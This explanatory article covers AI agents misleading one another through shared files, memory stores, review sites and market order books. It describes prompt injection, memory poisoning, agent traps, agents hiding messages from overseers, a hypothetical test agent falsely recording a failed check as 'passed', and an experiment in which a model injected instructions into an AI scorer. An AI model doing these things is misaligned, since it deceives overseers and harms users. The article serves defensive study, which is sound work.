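# How AI agents can mislead or harm one another by altering a shared environment

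## What a shared environment is and how one agent can mislead others through it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. At each step, it reads the latest information, chooses an action and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most current agents run on a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and individuals now run many agents at once. Some work as a team for one owner, while others have unrelated owners and never exchange messages. They still affect one another because they read and write the same files, web pages and databases.

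A shared environment is anything that several agents can observe and at least one of them can change. An agent that makes a change is a writer, and an agent that later relies on the changed thing is a reader. Most agents regularly act as both. A writer that makes a false or harmful change can mislead readers without contacting them.

### Everyday examples

A memory store is a collection of notes that agents keep from one task to the next. For example, if an airline's customer-service agents share a store, one agent can note that a passenger needs a wheelchair, and another can read the note a week later before rebooking her. A blackboard is a shared workspace for work in progress, where agents post partial results for all to read.

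A code repository holds a software project's source code and its past versions. One agent repairs a function, and another later builds on it, often without reading the repair. Package caches are less visible. Programmers assemble most software from ready-made components, called packages, and a cache keeps local copies so that nobody has to download the same package twice. An agent that needs a package for handling dates takes whatever copy the cache holds, so whoever put that copy there has chosen the code that every later user will run.

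On a shopping website, an agent compares kettles by reading reviews written by other customers or their agents. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests how easily planted text diverts agents that use the web. It runs on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because users can edit much of what appears there, such as reviews, comments, posts and bios. In a market, agents share the list of offers and prices. For example, a trading agent offers to buy a thousand shares, and other agents treat the offer as a sign of demand and raise their bids. A physical space can also be a shared environment. A cleaning robot can drop a radio tag at the door of each room it finishes so that the next robot can skip that room.

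The airline controls its own memory store and decides which agents may write to it. A public review site or a stock market is closer to a commons, a shared environment that many parties use and none fully controls. An owner who finds a false entry can delete it and change the rules the same day, but in a commons, whoever is harmed usually has to persuade someone else to act.

### Traces, and how they mislead

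Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, without direct messages. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build. A termite drops a ball of mud carrying a scent that makes the next termite more likely to drop its own ball on the same spot. The heap grows and attracts more mud, eventually forming pillars and arches that no termite planned. Ants returning with food lay scent trails that their nestmates follow, so the network of trails works as a memory outside any single ant. Much of Wikipedia grew in a similar way, with editors improving rough paragraphs left by strangers.

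Software agents can work this way without sharing a protocol, running at the same time or knowing that the others exist. The drawback is that a trace carries very little information about who left it or whether it is still accurate. An ant on a trail cannot tell which ant laid it or whether the food is still there, and it would follow a false trail just as readily.

Misleading a reader takes the same route as helping one:

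1. A writer makes a change.
2. The change persists after the writer has moved on.
3. A reader finds it in the course of ordinary work, without seeing who made it or why.
4. The reader acts on it.

Entries in a shared environment differ from conversation mainly because they persist. A single false entry can reach any number of readers, including agents started after it was written. Agents that read an entry often write to the environment in turn. If an agent copies a false figure into a summary under its own name, anyone who finds both documents may take them for independent confirmations.

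Readers seldom see who made a change because provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of information, when, and from which sources, is often incomplete. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that most organisations let agents act under the account of a human user or a software service. A log then shows which account was used but not which agent made the change. When agents delegate work to other agents, it is even harder to find out which one made the change.

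The change can be a false statement that the reader takes as fact, or a prompt injection, which is text placed in the data a language model will read and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives its task and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. Memory poisoning means placing false facts or hidden instructions in a store that agents consult in later tasks.

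### A status file with one wrong line

In a hypothetical case, three agents maintain the software of an online shop. The tester runs six checks each night and records the results in a status file, one line per check. The releaser reads the file at eight in the morning and publishes the new version if every line reads "passed". At noon the cleaner reads the same file and, if every check passed, deletes the previous version to save space.

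One night the payment check times out. The tester has to have a complete file ready by morning, so it enters "payments: passed". At eight the releaser finds six lines marked "passed" and publishes the new version. At noon the cleaner deletes the old one. Two days later the shop's bank reports that customers with foreign cards have paid twice. The engineer who investigates starts with the payment code and the releaser's log, which shows nothing wrong because the releaser followed its rule. The payments line in the file doesn't show who wrote it or link to a test run. The shop could have gone back to the old version within minutes if the cleaner hadn't deleted it.

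Two of the three agents did what their owner wanted, and testing the releaser by itself would not have found a fault. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security in such systems as "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. In the shop, the weak point is the rule that one word in a file is enough to trigger a release. If the line had included a link to the test log, the releaser could have found the time-out. Integrity monitoring, which means checking a shared environment for unexpected or unauthorised changes, would probably have missed the problem, because the tester was authorised to edit the file and "passed" was the usual entry.

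### What makes a manipulation subtle

Subtle manipulation is a change meant to mislead or harm readers that looks like ordinary use of the environment. The tester's edit qualifies as subtle manipulation if it entered "passed" knowing that the check had not finished. The tester had permission to make the edit, so there was no break-in for a security system to detect. The edit also looked normal, because that line reads "passed" on most mornings. The edit was made in a text file on a test server, but the harm appeared later, in customers' bank accounts.

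Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, observe that manipulative web content is often indistinguishable from harmless persuasive language. Its effects may also appear long after an agent has read it, which makes the damage hard to trace back to the page. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list these properties as separate dimensions along which attacks vary (including detectability, locality, time horizon and attributability) and argue that they compound. An attack that is hard to detect, spread across the system, slow and irreversible is a much more serious problem than one that is only hard to detect.

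Subtlety also depends on who is looking. An instruction in the hidden code of a web page is obvious to anyone who opens the code, but it goes unnoticed because hardly anyone does.

### Things it resembles

If the tester had sent the releaser a message reading "payments passed", that would have been an open lie. A message has a sender and an addressee, the releaser can reply and ask for the test log, and the exchange can stay on record under both names. An entry in a file has no addressee, and it also misleads readers the tester may never have heard of, such as the cleaner.

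An honest mistake can leave the same word in the file, for example if the tester misread the time-out as a pass. The file alone does not show whether the tester made a mistake or meant to deceive. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to examine the tester's log of its reasoning or find that its errors all favour the same result. The releaser is equally wrong in both cases, so a defence that protects the releaser does not need to establish the tester's intent.

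Suppose instead that ten agents start their tests on one server at the same moment and it stalls. This is a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource and together they ruin it. The harm travels through a shared environment, but no agent has been misled. Deception can also cause overuse. In what Franklin and colleagues call a congestion trap, an attacker plants a signal, such as a news headline, that sends many similar agents after the same limited resource at once.

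Agents can also cooperate through hidden notes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that share a message board with a human user. The agents coordinate to deceive the user by concealing messages in posts that look innocent to an overseer, a technique known as steganography. This gives the overseer a false picture of the board and harms the user, but the agent receiving a message understands it correctly.

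### Who is behind the change

In the status-file story, the tester wrote a false entry because it was a quicker way to finish its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. An outsider could have made the tester write the same line through a prompt injection in a web page it read, or a person with a password could have typed it. The file would look the same in all three cases.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose "source of intent" as a standard question about any attack. It asks whether a human operator set the harmful objective, whether the objective emerged from the agent's training, or whether a human set a broad goal and left the agent to choose the means. Depending on the answer, the remedy may be tighter access for users, different training rewards, closer monitoring of the agent's behaviour, or limits on what people delegate to it.

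An agent may plant a prompt injection for another agent without being asked to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained a language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate such models. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the model's instructions indicated that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got it to return 1000 on a scale from 0 to 10. When asked for the lowest score instead, it adapted the method and obtained −1000, though its training had included no example of that. It never tried to manipulate the scorer when the instructions indicated a human.

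The model was small and is now old, and the researchers had in effect shown it the trick beforehand, so the 4% is a poor guide to how often agents in use today would do this. The experiment does show that an ordinary goal and knowledge of the method can be enough, without an attacker. Outside the laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that separate runs of one model coordinated and interfered with each other through public code repositories, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

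### How researchers mapped the problem in 2025 and 2026

Hammond and colleagues, in a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price fixing by sellers. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

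This scheme has no separate entry for misleading others through a shared environment. Parts of the problem appear under information asymmetries, which include deception; network effects, which include the spread of errors; and multi-agent security, which includes agents that secretly poison the data other agents learn from. The status file example suggests why the problem doesn't fit under a single heading. The tester and releaser share an owner and broadly a goal, so their failure looks like miscoordination, but the same edit by a rival firm's agent would be conflict.

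Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include this problem in their definitions. In their terms, a multi-agent system consists of at least two AI agents that each decide for themselves, may know things the others do not, and affect one another "either through direct communication channels or by modifying shared environments". Multi-agent security then covers threats that arise or grow through either kind of interaction, and the paper lists "subtle manipulations of shared environments" alongside covert collusion as a typical case. An operator who has secured every message between agents therefore still has to secure the environment they share. They call their approach an "anticipatory posture" because they describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed. Their definition identifies where such manipulation could happen but doesn't estimate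 how often it does.

Franklin and colleagues start with a single agent visiting a web page. An agent trap is content in a page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit the agents that interact with it. They compare agents facing these traps to self-driving cars, which must recognise and reject tampered road signs. They sort traps by which part of the agent or its surrounding system each one targets.

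| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in a page's code that a browser does not display |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative wording that tilts an agent's summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection that agents search |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that induces an assistant to send out private data |
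| Systemic | Many agents together | A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of automated sales |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output that wears a reviewer down into approving it |

Cognitive state traps are largely the same as memory poisoning. Systemic traps come closest to the general problem, since they depend on many agents reading the same environment and reacting alike, often because they run on similar models. The framework mainly covers deliberate attackers, whether commercial, criminal or state. It barely covers agents that, like the tester, mislead others while pursuing their own task.

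Franklin, the paper's lead author, has described the evidence for some classes of trap more confidently than the paper does. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, he wrote that every type of trap "has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger, which Franklin and colleagues expect to grow as agents multiply. In one systemic trap, an attacker scatters harmless-looking fragments of an instruction across several sources for a team of agents to reassemble. The evidence for this trap comes from experiments on hidden triggers in language models, and the paper calls the multi-agent version "more hypothetical". Many of the categories had no standard test when the paper appeared. Franklin and colleagues asked for such tests, and for automated red-teaming, which means testing a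 system by deliberately trying to make it fail, before companies use agents where mistakes have serious consequences.

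## Formal models of hidden changes to a record that others read

Economists call this kind of manipulation signal jamming, and their theory of it predates AI agents. In signal jamming, one party secretly changes something observable that others use to infer a hidden fact. A formal model must specify what the writer gains if readers reach a certain conclusion, what the writer loses by making the change, and how readers draw conclusions. From these, one can calculate how large a change the writer will make and how far it will mislead each reader.

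### Price cuts that spoil a test

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, modelled a new firm that does not know whether its business will be profitable and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. An established rival can prey on the newcomer to interfere with that inference, for example by cutting prices so that the newcomer's profit falls. The newcomer already knows everything relevant about the rival, but the rival distorts the evidence in the newcomer's own accounts.

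Bolton, Brodley and Riordan give a numerical example in *Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy*. A firm thinks there is a 30% chance that demand for its new product is high. High demand would bring in $50,000, low demand $10,000, and the factory costs $30,000. Entering without knowing demand would bring in $22,000 on average, so the firm stays out. A small market trial costs $5,000 and shows whether demand is high. That information is worth $6,000 (a 30% chance of a $20,000 profit), so the trial is only just worth running. If the established firm could hide high demand in one trial out of five, the information would be worth only $4,800, and the newcomer would do better to skip the trial.

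The established firm can spoil the trial with secret discounts, so that the newcomer sees weak sales and concludes that demand is low. If it cuts its price openly instead, the newcomer knows that the figures are distorted but not by how much. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan reserve the term "signal jamming" for the open version and call the secret one "test market predation". The secret version is closer to an agent quietly editing a shared file.

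Their real-world example involves open interference. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began selling Folger coffee in a few cities in the eastern United States, where General Foods' Maxwell House was the leading brand. General Foods cut its price in those cities, at times below the cost of the unprocessed beans. In Syracuse it also launched a brand called Horizon, with packaging that imitated Folger's. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion into the East. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case in 1984 because it found that General Foods lacked market power. Every sale in Procter & Gamble's trial figures was real, so a record can mislead even when all its entries are true.

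Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, applied similar reasoning to careers. A manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the output and base the next wage on the ability they infer from it, so managers work harder to look more able. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect. Managers therefore "cannot fool the market", but they still have to work as hard as employers expect, because anyone who did less would look less able than they are. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors, which did not change the results qualitatively.

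### A worked example

Holmstrom's sum carries over to a shared record. Suppose a seller's agent can nudge a product's average rating on a review site that shopping agents read. Call the product's true quality t, and call the luck of which customers happened to leave reviews e. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they are independent, and they follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The seller's agent adds a hidden shift m, so the record is

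r = t + m + e

A reader who expects tampering to shift the rating r by M estimates quality as (r − M)/2. The reader halves r − M because quality and luck contribute equally to its variation. If the rating is 1.2, a reader who expects no tampering estimates 0.6, and one who expects a shift of 0.5 estimates 0.35.

The writer gains 1 for every unit by which the estimate rises and pays m²/2 for the change, so large changes cost disproportionately more. A little extra shift raises the estimate by half as much and costs m times as much. The writer stops where the gain and the cost are equal, at m = 0.5. M plays no part in that calculation, so the writer's best shift is the same whether its readers are naive or wary. On average, the outcomes are:

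| | Writer shifts the record by 0.5 | Writer leaves the record alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naive reader (expects no shift) | Estimate 0.25 too high; writer nets 0.125 | Estimate correct; writer nets 0 |
| Wary reader (expects a shift of 0.5) | Estimate correct; writer nets −0.125 | Estimate 0.25 too low; writer nets −0.25 |

Shifting leaves the writer 0.125 better off with either kind of reader. Wary readers are not misled on average, but the writer still takes a loss to make the change because it would lose more by stopping. Their wariness also hurts an honest writer, whose product looks 0.25 worse than it is because readers cannot tell from the rating that the writer left the record alone.

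The wary reader does well here only because it knows the exact shift. Suppose half of all writers shift their ratings by 0.5, the other half don't, and the reader can't tell them apart. If it subtracts the average shift of 0.25 from every rating, it overrates the first group's products by 0.25 and underrates the second group's by the same amount. These errors cancel out across the whole site, but that is little help to someone buying a single product.

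How much a writer can gain also depends on what else readers know. Holmstrom found that as employers see more of a manager's results, each new result changes their opinion less, and the manager's effort to impress them falls towards zero. The incentive lasts only if the manager's ability keeps changing. Similarly, a false review should matter most for a product with little history.

### More readers, same cost

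If N agents read the same rating, the writer's gain is multiplied by N, but the writer still pays for only one change, so its best shift rises from 0.5 to N/2. With ten readers, that shift is 5, and each naive reader overrates the product by 2.5. Wary readers subtract 5 from the rating, which makes an honest writer's product look 2.5 worse than it is.

The incentive grows because the readers share a record. It would not grow if the writer had to mislead ten readers through separate messages, with a penalty of m²/2 for each message. The writer would then choose a shift of 0.5 for each reader.

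A shift of 5 would be conspicuous, though, because without tampering, fewer than one rating in twenty in this example would be more than 3 away from the average. The term m²/2 only crudely represents the risk of discovery, and a real writer might prefer a much smaller change that nobody notices. A large audience makes even a small change worthwhile. A shift of 0.1 misleads a naive reader by only 0.05, but the errors of a thousand such readers add up to 50.

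Spoofing in financial markets, where a trader places orders it plans to cancel, likewise misleads everyone who infers demand from the same order book.

### How many checks it takes to notice

Whether a shift is subtle depends on its size relative to the noise and on how many entries somebody can check. Suppose an auditor picks n entries whose true values it can find out, subtracts the truth from each record and averages the differences. If nobody has shifted the records, the average should be close to 0. The number of independent checks the auditor needs is

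n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

where δ is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number z₁ sets the rate of false alarms and z₂ the chance of catching a real shift. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean* offers this formula as an online calculator. For a 5% false-alarm rate z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detection z₂ is 0.842.

Averaging reduces noise, so the average of n checks has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The auditor raises the alarm if the average exceeds 1.645 × σ/√n, which would happen 5% of the time by chance if there were no shift. To be detected 80% of the time, a real shift must exceed that threshold by another 0.842 × σ/√n. So δ must equal 2.487 × σ/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

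A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 25 checks to detect, and a shift of a tenth takes about 620. Halving the shift quadruples the work. These figures also assume favourable conditions:

- The auditor knows which way the writer would push. If it doesn't, it needs the two-sided version of the formula, found in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, and the numbers rise to 32 and 785.
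- The auditor can look up the truth. If it can only compare ratings with the known average for such products, differences in quality add to the noise and it needs twice as many checks.
- The writer shifts every entry. If it adds 0.5 to only one entry in ten, the average moves by 0.05, and a test of the average needs about 2,500 checks.
- The checks are independent. If they all rely on one outdated catalogue, more of them add very little.

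With only one entry to check, the auditor would catch a shift of half a standard deviation about 13% of the time. But many records are not noisy. In the status-file story, anyone who looked at the test log would have seen that "passed" was false.

### When a change counts as deception

The signal-jamming model simply assumes a writer who wants to raise the reader's estimate. With a real agent, somebody has to establish that from its behaviour. Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for this purpose in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned it into a program. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if:

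1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and the statement is false;
3. S does not believe the statement.

"Believes" and "intentionally" refer only to behaviour here. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer mind acting differently once something else guaranteed that outcome. The definition is causal because applying it means changing part of the situation and working out how the agent would respond.

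Sahbane and colleagues illustrate it with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It gets 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 for holding its ground if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker sees what the defender does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak one. Because weak defenders are rare, the attacker does best to attack only those that retreat. A weak defender therefore holds its ground and gets 2 points instead of 1. The attacker believes this defender is strong, since it would have attacked had it seen the weakness. If the weak defender were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would retreat and get 3 points, so it holds its ground in order to prevent the attack, and all three conditions are met.

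The same questions apply to the status file. The statement "the payment check passed" was false, and the releasing agent believed it but the tester did not. Whether this was deception therefore depends on whether the tester intended the release. To test that, suppose the releaser would have published the new version whatever the file contained. If the tester's only goal was to deliver six results by morning, it would still have written "passed", so it did not intend the release and did not deceive the releaser. If its owner rewarded it for on-time releases, it could just as well have recorded the time-out, so it wrote "passed" to bring about the release, which would be deception.

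Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this test of intention further in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues note that the law also recognizes a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Under that notion, a tester that knew how the releaser worked would be responsible for the release. Their test of intention does count steps toward a goal as intended, so a robot that has to stop others from switching it off in order to fetch coffee intends to stop them.

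The definition is also hard to apply to shared environments because it compares one writer with one reader. The status file also misled a cleaning agent, which deleted the old version of the software. If the tester had never heard of the cleaner, it could not have intended the deletion, even if it had deceived the releaser. Someone could also plant a false entry without a particular reader in mind. An investigator could treat all likely readers as a single party, but would then have to decide which readers to include.

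Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways to train agents not to deceive. The first removes the agent's influence on the other party during training. This produced an honest defender in the war game, but the agent learned nothing in a second game, where it could score only by helping or misleading its partner in guessing a number. In a shared environment, this method would remove useful traces along with misleading ones. The second method, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception before the agent may adopt it, and it produced the best honest policy in both games. The check covers every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with few situations but probably not for an agent that edits a code repository.

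### Harmful changes without intention

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a program can learn to change its environment for its own benefit without any sign of a plan. They studied programs whose outputs affect their later inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy score by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Its designers want the better predictions, but the score rewards both methods.

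In one of their tests, a learner plays repeated rounds against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the present round, so it should never cooperate, and ordinary learning algorithms almost never did. Then they added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though the rewards were the same and each learner still counted only the present round. Learners that happened to cooperate had improved their own environment for later rounds, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them.

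Even without selection by an outer loop, a standard algorithm called Q-learning cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so it credited its current cooperation with points that came from cooperating in the previous round. In a simulated news service, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one's improvements benefited another learner. This largely stopped the behaviour in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

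Whether these learners intended to change their environment depends on whether "the agent" means the learner alone or the learner together with the process that selected it. The rotation works much like the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Learners mostly stopped cooperating once their own choices no longer determined the environment they would meet. By this test, the training process as a whole acted for the sake of the richer environment, although no single learner could look one round ahead.

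No other agent read the changed environment in these experiments, but one could. Suppose a company runs fifty testing agents and keeps copying those whose software ships soonest. If a few of them happen to record time-outs as passes, the habit would spread without any agent reasoning about the releaser or anyone asking for it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it reasons or plans about what the behaviour will achieve. They write about the manipulation of people and expect that much of it would come from training incentives.

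Some researchers therefore leave intention out of their definitions of deception. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. To tell deception from error, the researchers look for signals that become more frequent as they benefit the sender more, that recur in similar situations, and that demonstrably change what the receiver does. The fleet of testers would meet that description, but the single tester whose only goal was to have six results by morning would not, because the release brought it no benefit.

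A standard that also covers that tester has to rest on what the tester or its owner could have foreseen. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, mentions that when an AI system has no clear intention of its own, one can look to the intention of its designer or user, or to the foreseeable effects of its actions, as negligence law does. Anyone who knew the releaser's rule could have foreseen what a false "passed" would lead to. This standard seems the most useful of the three for deciding who should pay for the damage. The stricter definitions are better suited to finding out whether an agent's training has given it a reason to mislead.

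### Where language-model agents depart from the models

The wary reader in the worked example has to know that somebody can change the record and what they would gain or lose by doing so. A language-model agent that opens a product page usually knows none of this. If it takes the rating at face value, it acts like the naive reader in the table, and only experiments can show how often current models do that. An agent could also be too suspicious. In the experiment behind *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, players jammed the signal more when future rounds counted for more, as the theory predicts, but the players deciding whether to enter the market mistakenly stayed out even when nobody had jammed anything.

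Writers may not calculate their changes either. The film-reviewing model that Hammond and colleagues tested pushed its score far beyond the top of the scale instead of shifting it by a small, carefully chosen amount. Chen and colleagues object more generally that game-theoretic accounts assume full rationality and overlook deception that results from accidents of training.

AI agents may also remember less than the employers in Holmstrom's model. His managers gradually lose the incentive to impress because employers remember their record. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones may give a seller's hundredth rating as much weight as the first, and the incentive to shift the rating would then never fade.

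The model assumes that a record contains only facts, and this is the hardest assumption to fix. In the model, a changed record can shift the reader's estimate but not the reader's goal, whereas a prompt injection can replace the goal. The wary reader defended itself by subtracting the expected shift and halving the rest, but no such correction exists for a line that tells an agent to delete a folder. The detection formula doesn't help much either, because one planted instruction among ten thousand honest entries barely changes any average, so a person or program has to examine the entries themselves. A reader that obeys the instruction may also copy it into other records, where it can reach new readers without further work by the writer.

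## Simulations of markets and robot swarms

A simulation can include dozens of traders or a thousand ants, each reacting to changes that the others have made. Researchers can run it with and without a misleading agent and measure the difference. Most of this work predates language-model agents and uses short programs that cannot communicate directly, so they can deceive one another only by changing the environment.

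### The order book and spoofing

Most financial exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share (the best bid) is $99 and the lowest offer to sell (the best ask) is $101. A buyer who offers $101 trades at once, while one who offers $98 waits behind the $99 bid. If far more people are waiting to buy than to sell, the price will probably rise.

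In spoofing, a form of signal jamming, a trader places orders that it plans to cancel before anyone accepts them. For example, a trader that owns shares posts a huge bid at $98 while someone else is bidding $99. Sellers will take the higher bid first, so the trader runs little risk of having to buy. Other traders take the huge bid as a sign of strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels its order.

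The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010. Spoofing is hard to spot because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that half of all orders last less than a second. They also describe the case of Navinder Sarao, whom US prosecutors charged in 2015. Sarao allegedly placed about $200 million in orders before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Later research has cast doubt on whether his orders caused the crash.

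### What a spoofer does to a simulated market

Wang and Wellman built the first version of their simulated market in 2017, and the 2021 paper extends it. Either 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security, whose true value drifts up and down around a fixed average. Each trader gets an imprecise private estimate of that value. Some traders judge what the security is worth from this estimate alone. Others also read the order book, which lists the waiting orders. They use the orders around the last few trades to estimate how likely an order at each price is to succeed, then pick the price with the best expected gain.

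The spoofer keeps a bid for 200 units just below the best bid, in a market where everyone else trades one unit at a time. A trader that reads the order book takes an unfilled bid for 200 units at $98 as evidence that $98 is too low to attract a seller, so it bids more. The simulated spoofer reacts instantly whenever the best bid changes, so nobody accepts its fake order.

Wang and colleagues let traders choose among eleven strategies, four of which used the order book. They then searched for equilibria, mixtures of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching. Without a spoofer, at least some traders used the book at equilibrium in most of the market settings they tried. Using it also helped the market as a whole. In the calmest market with 28 traders, the traders together earned about 99% of the greatest possible gain from trade, compared with 92% when nobody could use the book.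 Prices also stayed closer to the true value.

The researchers then added a spoofer without changing the other traders' strategies. Prices rose in every setting, more so with 28 traders than with 65. Where most traders read the order book, the error tended to grow, because each reader's higher bids reinforced the others' belief that demand was strong. Traders who ignored the book pulled prices back towards the true value. The spoofer's effect also weakened near the end of trading, when all traders had gathered more private estimates.

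In the 28-trader markets, book readers together lost 184 points on average, out of a total gain from trade of around 18,000, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19. Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. In a separate test where it bought and later sold a single unit, it earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. A spoofer with more units to sell could presumably earn more from the same fake order.

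Later simulations showed similar effects in other markets. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), only ten of about a thousand ordinary traders predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing harmed those ten, and larger fake orders harmed them more, up to a limit. *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in highly liquid markets, which have plenty of orders to trade against.

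### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

Wang and colleagues tried remedies that don't require anyone to identify the spoofer. In the first, the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the book. A spoofer then has to place its fake order further from the best bid, where it has less effect, and cannot easily see how many real orders are ahead of it.

In a market where the asset's value was fairly steady and traders' private estimates of it were poor, hiding one price level on each side of the order book made spoofing unprofitable. It also restored about a third of what the ordinary traders had lost to the spoofer. The remedy failed in a market where the asset's value changed sharply. When the exchange hid four levels there, every trader stopped using the order book, and their total gain was about 39,700, compared with about 41,700 when the book was fully visible and a spoofer was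 active. A spoofer could send small test orders to discover the hidden prices, but in the simulations the effort and risk generally outweighed the gains.

The second remedy leaves the order book open, but its readers ignore the second-best price level, just behind the best bid, where fake orders do the most damage. This cost them little, because most of the useful information is in the best bid and ask. With this option available, spoofing no longer significantly reduced the traders' total gain. A spoofer could move its order further down the book, but earned less by doing so. A third remedy, in which readers adjusted the prices they had calculated, raised profits with or without a spoofer but gave no clear protection against spoofing.

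### Programs that discover manipulation

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the spoofer's strategy themselves. Other programs have found such strategies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review of AI risks in finance, describes a simulated trader that was rewarded only for profit and learned to spoof using only the ability to place and cancel limit orders. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention another profit-seeking program that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published reference price.

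Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that any learning algorithm can come to manipulate the order book unintentionally, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this. In their model, the manipulation is in the sequence of orders, so an inspector who checked each order separately would find nothing wrong.

According to *The Agentic Regulator*, a generative model learned to make its spoofing look like market making, the legitimate business of constantly offering both to buy and to sell. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that spoofing became less effective as it was adapted to evade better and better detectors. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even if it doesn't catch every spoofer.

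### False trails in an ant colony

Robot swarms are groups of simple robots that work without a central controller, and some designs copy the way ants use trails of scent, or pheromones. In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) simulated a colony of 1,024 ants to see how easily such trails could mislead it. An ant searching for food lays a "home" scent. Once it finds food, it follows the home scent back to the nest and lays a "food" scent on the way. The food scent is strongest near the food and gradually evaporates. A searching ant samples random points nearby and turns towards the one with the most food scent.

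The researchers replaced a few ants with "detractors", which lay food scent without having found any food. The scent they lay returns to full strength whenever they pass the nest, so the strongest false scent builds up around the nest, where every ant begins its search. Ants that leave the nest then circle near it instead of reaching the food.

With 32 detractors, or 3.13% of the colony, the other ants collected an average of 0.14 pieces of food each instead of 21.74. When the false scent never evaporated, four detractors cut the harvest to about 5% of normal. Ants that found food got home without trouble because the detractors did not alter the home scent. Aswale and colleagues note that a malfunctioning robot could lay the same false trail.

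The defence is a third scent, which serves as a warning. Each honest ant has limited patience, which runs down while it follows a food trail without finding food. As its patience falls, the ant lays more warning scent. Where the warning scent is stronger than the food scent, ants ignore the trail. The table gives results for well-chosen patience settings.

| Share of detractors | How fast the false scent evaporates | Food per honest ant, no defence | Food per honest ant, with warnings |
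|---|---|---|---|
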